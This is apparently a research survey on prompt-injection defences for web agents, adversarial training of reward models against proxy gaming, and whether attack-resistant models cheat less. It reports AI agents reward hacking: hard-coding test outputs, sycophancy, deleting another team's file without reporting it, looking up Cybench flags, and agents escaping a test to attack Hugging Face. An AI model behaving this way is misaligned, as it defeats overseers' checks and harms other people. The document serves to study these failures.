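The prepared branches allow an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many programs include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one, and the agent will click it and land on the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this because the agent never leaves its program. Zingrillo and colleagues tested 74 attacks of this general kind, and 65 succeeded against the adapted CaMeL, compared with 67 against an ordinary agent.

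Before the agent sees the screen, COBRA attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and what values it may submit. It enforces these limits on the web requests and tool calls that clicks produce, because an action's meaning is clearer there than in the clicks themselves. None of the 199 attacks in the researchers' benchmark succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of the adapted CaMeL's performance on harmless tasks. The researchers designed that benchmark around COBRA's own components, so COBRA's results on outside tests are more informative.

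One such test used 21 attacks from *WASP*. With only a list of allowed sites, COBRA blocked five attacks that contacted other sites but missed 14 that misused an allowed one. Adding a description of each site's operations let it block all 19. The other two attacks depended on the meaning of text in an otherwise permitted comment, and COBRA doesn't check meaning.

Few sites publish such descriptions, and COBRA can't detect actions that bypass web requests and tool calls, such as a desktop program writing to disk. Using Claude Sonnet 5 throughout, COBRA also completed only 39% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, compared with 51% for the same model without its restrictions.

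## Reward models under optimisation: does adversarial training reduce proxy gaming?

A policy trained on a reward model's scores can learn to exploit any errors in them. The defences described so far address a different threat, hostile text written by someone else. Adversarial training of the reward model should make its errors harder to exploit, and in experiments it has delayed or reduced proxy gaming but not prevented it.

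### How the true score peaks and falls

Measuring proxy gaming with human judges is expensive, because they would have to rate a great many answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. Whatever this "gold" model preferred counted as better by definition. The experiment had four steps:

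1. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against one of the proxies.
4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

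KL = average over answers y from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The divergence is zero if the optimised policy π matches π₀ exactly, and it grows as π assigns more probability to answers that π₀ rarely produces. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9.

The proxy score kept rising as the divergence grew, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

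best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. Halving β would therefore double the highest achievable gold score and allow four times the KL divergence before the score declines. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment up to n = 60,000.

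Larger proxies had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a gradual improvement in robustness. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

The pattern also occurs without artificial judges. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of an online course on training from human feedback, describes it as recurring in this kind of training. It can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that nearly the same curve fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

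### The argument for a robust scorer

If larger proxies do better because they are more robust, then adversarial training might lower β without a larger model. This argument depends on four claims:

- Policies game a reward model by finding answers that it scores wrongly.
- Adversarial training corrects the errors that a policy would find.
- The remaining errors are too rare for the policy to exploit.
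- An answer that the reward model scores correctly is a good answer.

The claim about errors is only partly right, because some of the gap between score and quality is ordinary noise. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with score s, the average quality is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 has an average quality of 1.5, because the optimiser has selected partly for luck. A more accurate scorer would reduce this kind of error, but resistance to attacks would do little about it. Under this model, though, true quality keeps rising with the score, so such noise cannot explain the eventual fall in quality.

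Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Such errors are a more promising target for adversarial training.

### Optimising against a robust classifier

The clearest early evidence that robust models make better objectives to optimise comes from images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used an adversarial attack to generate pictures. They started from a random blur with roughly the colours and layout of a class such as "dog", then used projected gradient descent to raise the classifier's score for that class, within a limit on the total change.

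Changing images to raise an adversarially trained classifier's score produced recognisable and varied pictures. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) explains that the same procedure on an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible, meaningless changes. The robust classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet pictures correctly, yet raising its score added features that people associate with the class.

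One score also overstated the quality of the pictures. The Inception Score, which uses a separate classifier to rate generated pictures, gave them 259 on ImageNet, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. On a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, BigGAN did far better, with 7.4 against 36.0 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues think the Inception Score was inflated because their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer to other classifiers. So even a search against a robust classifier produced some features that another classifier rated too highly.

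*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies adversarial training to design problems, such as finding a better protein sequence, robot body or superconducting material. An engineer trains a network f on a fixed set of past designs and their measured results, then searches for the design with the highest predicted result. The search tends to find designs that f wrongly predicts to be excellent.

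Their method finds such designs during training and lowers their scores. It minimises

½ · E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α · ( E_adv[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)] )

The first part fits the measured results y. The second lowers the predictions for adversarial designs and raises those for real designs to compensate. The method finds the adversarial designs by taking 50 gradient ascent steps from real ones. If α is too small, the network still overrates bad designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the existing data.

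The method did best on four of seven tasks, and overall it beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16. The final search takes 50 steps, the same number as in training, so the optimiser stays in the region where the network has learned to score cautiously. Language model training has no built-in match between the range searched when training the scorer and how far the policy will move.

### Adversarial training for text scorers

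In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models and then trained policies against them. They also studied two kinds of search-engine model that score how relevant a passage is to a query. Failure is clearly defined for all these models. For example, a reward model fails if it scores a rejected answer above the preferred one just because someone has scrambled some of the rejected answer's words.

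Three of the attacks edit a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens using the HotFlip method, which needs the scorer's weights.
- Plausible swaps use a second language model to suggest words that fit the context, so the result is more readable.

Each attack tries 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

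The defences mostly use much weaker versions of these attacks. For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the researchers make a single change x′ to each training answer x and add a penalty if its score s goes up:

w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Other methods tested were projected gradient descent (PGD) on the token embeddings and training the model to give paraphrases similar scores. A combined method used everything except the paraphrase training. The table shows attack success rates on 3-billion-parameter reward models, using 300 rejected answers. The average number of steps needed is in brackets, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps.

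| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
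| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on simple edits helped against gradient-guided swaps and vice versa, but neither helped much against inserted sentences. In the search-engine models, training against one kind of attack sometimes made them more vulnerable to another. The combined method was the most robust overall and lowered the reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

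The results in the plausible swaps column are the most worrying for reinforcement learning. Of the three editing attacks, this one produces text most like what a policy would write, and it still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined defence, although the defence raised the average number of search steps from 49 to 83.

A better reward model is not necessarily more robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three strong public reward models from one family, trained on 26 million comparisons. The middle-sized model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better as the models got larger. This makes it harder to interpret Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies held up better under optimisation.

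### The reinforcement-learning test

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies against ordinary and robust reward models of the same size, with two strengths of KL penalty on the policy's drift. Gemini 3 Flash judged the trained policies' answers to 1,774 prompts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Reward model compared with the ordinary one | KL penalty | Robust preferred | Tie | Ordinary preferred |
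|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined training, medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Combined training, medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| Combined training, high strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Combined training, high strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The advantage is between about four and seven percentage points and was statistically significant in all four comparisons. Policies trained with the robust reward models also drifted less. The high-strength model predicted human preferences on held-out data slightly worse than the ordinary one but produced a better policy, so its advantage probably came from robustness rather than greater accuracy.

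The researchers conclude that robust reward models reduce proxy gaming, but they infer this from the judge's preferences and the lower drift, without a gold score to show when quality peaked. The judge is itself a language model and might share the reward model's weaknesses, such as a bias toward a certain style. Attack tests have shown that such judges can be fooled. Lower drift could also mean that the robust reward model gave the policy less to learn from.

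The test also did not involve extreme optimisation. Under the weaker penalty, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model still beat the original Llama model by 55.5% to 39.2%, so its answers had not become worse than before training. The experiment is fairly good evidence of a small benefit in a normal training run, but little evidence of what would happen if training continued for ten times as long.

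### Attackers that learn

Single edits are a poor imitation of a policy, which can rewrite its whole answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* instead trains a second policy to attack the scorer, using a method called Adv-RM. The attacker looks for answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. Its reward is

R₁(y) − λ · R₂(y), provided that R₁(y) is above average for the prompt

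where R₁ is the target, R₂ is the other model and λ is usually greater than 1. If R₁ is not above average, the attacker gets a low reward.

People compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones for three leading reward models. The attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, where success meant that the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher but people preferred the ordinary one. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

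The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, policies trained with the resulting model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold model, the best true score rose only slightly. The main gain was that quality stayed near its peak for longer, which helps a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training.

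Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. A simpler method, which pairs each prompt with random answers to other prompts, was also highly competitive, though its training was less stable.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared Adv-RM with a different use of adversarial training. They trained a policy called the Hacker to exploit a fixed reward model, and a small classifier called the Auditor to recognise its exploits from the reward model's activations. The Hacker received a higher reward if the Auditor also failed to detect the exploit, and both kept learning.

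The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward

R(y) · A(y)^γ

where A(y) is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and γ sets how severe the reduction is. In a set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its scores barely separated them. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%.

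The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming is how often it exploits visible tests instead of solving the problem, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Programs passing hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
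| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

This experiment measures proxy gaming more directly than the others here, and it suggests that adversarial training reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers removed about 73% of the increase in sycophancy and 46% of the increase in code gaming, while Adv-RM removed 60% and 39%. With either method, about a third of the programs still gamed the tests, compared with fewer than one in 25 before reinforcement learning. The exact differences deserve some caution because GPT-4 classified which programs were gaming the tests, and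 the researchers were comparing their own method with competitors.

Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor does better because it checks every answer throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model. However, the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. Together, the reward model and Auditor form a new scorer, and a policy trained against it for long enough might learn to exploit its errors too.

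The Auditor also generalises unevenly. When trained on sycophancy, it could detect answers padded for length, and when trained on length padding, it could detect sycophancy. Transfer to or from code gaming was only slightly better than chance. The Hacker's gaming generalised more easily. After it was trained only on code gaming, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it had never been rewarded for flattery.

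### Scorers that check reasoning step by step

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which should make a lucky or bluffed final answer less likely to score well. *Reward Under Attack* tested two open models of this kind under different forms of pressure. The researchers first searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. They then trained a small policy by reinforcement learning, using only the process reward model's score as the reward.

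| | Skywork 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of flawed solutions | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| With 100 optimised tokens added | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Score reached by reinforcement learning | Above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy during that training | At most about 4% | Fell to 0% |

The Qwen model was the more robust scorer under the token attack, but reinforcement learning pushed the score it gave to the maximum within 100 steps. The policy learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," and stop. Qwen's model is trained to find the first wrong step, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so a solution with no mathematics scored well because it had no wrong step. The token attack missed this because it only added text to existing solutions and never removed the reasoning.

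The policy trained on Skywork's score wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The policy had scored 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. In an earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions had hardly changed the scores from a larger Skywork model. A scorer can therefore appear to ignore style in a static rewording test even though a policy trained against a similar scorer learns to exploit it.

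These tests are small, using eight solutions to find the tokens and eight more to check them. The policy was also too weak to solve most of the problems, so gaming was nearly the only way for it to score well. *Reward Under Attack* still shows that resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to what will happen under reinforcement learning. It does not show that adversarial training fails, because the developers had not trained either scorer that way.

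### Why rarer errors may only delay gaming

Even a large improvement in robustness can be used up by more optimisation. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to a fraction q of the answers a policy writes, and that such an answer beats all the others. The chance that best-of-n selects one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Answers wrongly scored top | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
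| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |

When choosing from 1,000 answers, making the errors ten times rarer lowers the failure rate from 63% to about 10%. Choosing from 10,000 answers brings it back to 63%. The KL divergence at which the failure rate reaches 63% therefore rises from 5.9 to 8.2.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a similar result. The policy that best balances score against drift multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the wrongly scored answers score Δ and all others score zero. The wrong answers then make up half of what the policy writes when

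Δ/λ = log( (1 − q)/q )

The right-hand side is 6.9 if q is 1 in 1,000 and 9.2 if q is 1 in 10,000. Making errors ten times rarer therefore allows the penalty to be only 25% weaker before half the answers are bad.

The examples assume that the errors are scattered among answers the starting model writes. Best-of-n can only choose from such answers. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in many small steps, and the policy can end up writing answers that the starting model would almost never have written. The reward model's adversarial training may not have covered those answers. Tamber and colleagues trained on single edits, and Adv-RM's attacker found only answers on which two reward models disagreed.

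One remedy is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if developers collect fresh human comparisons and train a new proxy in each of k equal stages, the final true score rises by β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which the team did not test. The approach resembles generating fresh attacks while training an image classifier, but each update needs reliable new labels from people.

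### Limits on how far the policy may drift

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and limit the policy's drift. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the true score available at a given divergence. It only made the policy settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping training sooner would have. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

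Beigi and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training can work better than a KL penalty, which limits how far a model drifts from its starting point. The KL penalty reduced code gaming from 56.9% to 43.7%, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests also fell, from 37.1% to 34.8%. Adv-RM, which uses adversarial training, reduced gaming further and kept that share at 37.3%. A better reward model can favour useful changes over harmful ones, whereas a KL penalty restricts both.

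Still, every scorer needs some stopping point, and the amount of preference data helps determine where it should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing from many possible answers whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they prove that the average gain in quality is at most

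σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Below the point where the two terms are equal, more drift can bring more quality. Beyond it, the data cannot support any further gain, and continued optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

For example, if p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, that point is at a KL divergence of 7.6 and the greatest possible gain is 3.9σ. With ten times as much data, the point moves to 9.9 and the greatest possible gain rises to about 4.5σ. Useful drift increases by 2.3, as it did with a tenfold cut in errors in the best-of-n example, because both increases depend on a logarithm.

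Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew almost exactly in line with the square root of log M. A formula using log M itself fitted nearly as well on the smallest proxies, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact law.

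The theoretical limit holds however the developer trains the reward model, but it assumes the comparisons were chosen without knowledge of the answers' quality. Adversarial training breaks this assumption by seeking out answers that the current reward model gets wrong, so it might extract more from each comparison than the limit allows. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive data collection to future work.

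KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of danger. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence, while a policy can drift far without affecting either score. Reinforcement learning diverged much more than best-of-n to reach the same result, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

### A robust score for the wrong thing

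Even if a reward model reproduced its human raters' judgements perfectly on every possible answer, a policy could still game it wherever the raters were wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A perfect copy of those judgements would reward the same trick. Their experiment cannot measure this problem, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

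Robust training doesn't ensure that a scorer learns the intended feature. Santurkar and colleagues tried turning horses into zebras by raising a robust classifier's "zebra" score. They warn that a classifier can rely on the background instead of the animal if the task is too easy, and they ran into this with one type of robust classifier. Small changes to a picture might not fool such a classifier, but optimising the picture to raise its score would change the background.

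Adversarial training can correct such an error only if something marks the resulting answers as bad. Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this, but if both models were trained on the preferences of people who like being agreed with, both may score flattery highly. Beigi and colleagues give this as the reason Adv-RM left more sycophancy than their own method. They checked their Auditor's examples of good answers against separate measures for each task, but acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other fixes.

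## Do models that resist attacks also cheat less?

A more robust reward model can reduce the cheating that a policy learns from it. This does not establish whether an agent trained to resist jailbreaks and injections also cheats less when nobody attacks it. In public test results, some models that resist attacks also cheat less, but there are clear exceptions. No published experiment seems to have hardened a model against attacks and then measured how often it cheats.

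### What Gray Swan measures

The most useful public data come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Three kinds of test on the tracker matter here.

| Test | What the model faces | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Jailbreaks seeking help with weapons, in one message or over several | Chance that a single attempt succeeds |
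| Indirect prompt injection | Hostile instructions in material the agent reads | Chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds |
| Reward hacking | Ordinary tasks | Share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios |

The misuse tests cover 54 models and the cheating test covers 20. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. It collects attacks through public competitions, which have tested 147 models since September 2024.

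Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

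Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and keeps editorial control of the results. It is also working with Nvidia, whose models it tests, on 12 further benchmarks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a reason for other groups to repeat the tests, though they don't show that the results are biased.

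### Comparing the scores

The next table combines figures from the tracker's front page and from press coverage of its launch, so it has gaps. The injection figures for Gemini come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from an earlier Gray Swan test, which may have used different attacks. Lower figures are better throughout.

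| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Injection, 15 attacks | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | – | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | – | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | – | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 2.3% | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.5% | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 2.0% | 14.1% |

The ranges for Argon and Carbon are those of Google's Gemini 4 models as a group.

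Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

when there are no ties. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The first three models come in the same order on chemical jailbreaks, biological jailbreaks and cheating, so ρ is 1. But n is only 3, and two unrelated rankings of three models agree perfectly one time in six. Two of the three models also come from the same developer. A comparison of all 20 models in the cheating test would be more informative, though even there ρ would have to exceed about 0.45 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

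The injection results differ at the top of the table, where Argon and Carbon were the two most resistant models and the Claude models were close behind. On cheating, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and every Gemini 4 model ranked below them. Claude Opus 5 is a clearer exception, because it resisted injections very well but cheated in 14.1% of runs. Its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%.

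Models that resist attacks poorly also tend to cheat often. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai were also among the most frequent cheaters, with rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. Two closed models cheated even more often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

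Small differences in these rankings mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. The columns also use different units. Argon's 2.3% covers 15 attacks and would be about 0.16% per attack if attempts were independent, so it isn't directly comparable to Astra's 1.4% chance of a chemical jailbreak in one attempt.

### Three other causes of a correlation

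Even if the full data showed a strong correlation, it wouldn't follow that training against attacks reduces cheating, because both results could depend on who developed the model. The following invented figures show how.

| Model | Attack success | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, first model | 1% | 3% |
| Company A, second model | 2% | 2% |
| Company A, third model | 3% | 1% |
| Company B, first model | 11% | 13% |
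| Company B, second model | 12% | 12% |
| Company B, third model | 13% | 11% |

Within each company, the more robust models cheat more (ρ = −1). Across all six models, robust models appear to cheat less (ρ = 0.54), but only because Company A's models do better on both measures. Real developers do seem to differ consistently. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested models in eight settings where they could exploit a badly specified task, and found the highest rates of exploitation in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models.

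Capability is another possible common cause. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how closely safety benchmarks track capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and extracted a single component that explained about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position on that component as its capabilities score, then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

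Scores on two benchmarks that developers used to measure alignment correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this standard the two alignment benchmarks were hardly distinct from capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, though they add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

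The same arithmetic applies to attack resistance and honesty on tasks. If each correlates with capability at 0.7, and nothing else links them, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A researcher can remove this effect with a partial correlation:

r_ah·c = (r_ah − r_ac · r_hc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_hc²))

Here a is attack resistance, h is honesty on tasks and c is capability. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero. The correction works only for causes the researcher has measured, and few developers publish enough about their training for researchers to measure the rest.

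A developer may also train against cheating separately. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. This gave OpenAI an obvious reason to train against cheating. If it did so while also training against prompt injection, its next models would improve on both even if neither kind of training affected the other.

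### Reasons to expect carry-over

An agent that obeys an injected instruction has stopped doing the task its user gave it, and so has an agent that edits its own tests. Training a model to keep to the intended task could therefore reduce both behaviours. This is most plausible for cheating that involves unauthorised actions, such as deleting another team's file, because a model that has learned to check who can authorise an action might also detect that nobody authorised the deletion.

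Habits learned on one kind of task can spread to others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks had similar structures, which makes spread easier. But Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that two open models trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks also cheated in environments built quite differently. Beigi and colleagues also found that training on code gaming increased flattery. These examples of bad habits spreading make it more believable that a good habit could too, so that learning to resist injections would make a model cheat less, but none of the three studies tested that.

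Agents can also pick up cheating from what they read, much as they pick up injected instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

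Training a model to ignore commands from web pages could leave it just as likely to copy cheats. The record in these experiments was a legitimate source showing how a teammate had solved the problem, and a model can copy an example that contains no instructions. A model that treats outside text with more suspicion might still copy fewer cheats.

### Reasons to doubt it

Vaid's experiments also contain the best evidence against carry-over. In the first round the shared record was empty, so the agents had nothing to copy and no hostile text that a defence could have taught them to recognise. Even so, 33% cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

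Some defences against jailbreaks, such as Anthropic's classifiers, don't change the model, so it is as likely to cheat on its unit tests as before. Refusal training changes the model, but it teaches the model which topics to avoid, and these don't include coding tasks with weak tests.

Hardening could even make models cheat more. Adversarial training by reinforcement learning relies on automatic graders, and GPT-Red's attacker learned to exploit one. A defender trained long enough with a faulty grader might do the same, then cheat on other tasks too. This is a conjecture, but it is based on the same evidence that habits spread between tasks as the argument that resisting attacks carries over to cheating less.

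### Telling models not to cheat

A simpler intervention is to forbid cheating in the prompt. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried this on 22 models from seven developers. Each model attempted 23 hacking exercises from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The models could search the web, so they could look up published solutions.

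The researchers ran every exercise under three conditions. The first gave no instruction about cheating. In the second, the prompt told the agent to exploit the real vulnerability and not to look for the flag or solution elsewhere. In the third, the prompt listed the forbidden actions, said the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure. A language model judged each record, and a program then searched for signs of cheating that the model had missed. The model reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained.

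| | No instruction | Simple ban | Detailed ban with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Exercises solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The middle column leaves out one model whose run failed. Passes fell as the ban became stricter, but honest solutions rose, so agents had been cheating on exercises they could solve honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 exercises with no instruction, eight of them honestly, and 20 under the simple ban, all honestly.

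The effect of banning cheating varied a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat in 30% of runs with no instruction, 70% under the simple ban and none under the detailed one. In the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) counts four models in which a ban increased cheating. Eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating under the detailed ban, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards looking for the flag in the test's own files.

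These figures probably overstate the agents' natural tendency to cheat and may also overstate how well the bans reduce it. Agents given no instruction hadn't been told that web searches were off limits, and some may have treated them as a permitted tool. The detailed ban differed from the simple one in both its list of forbidden actions and its threat, so the experiment can't show whether the agents understood the rules better or expected to be caught.

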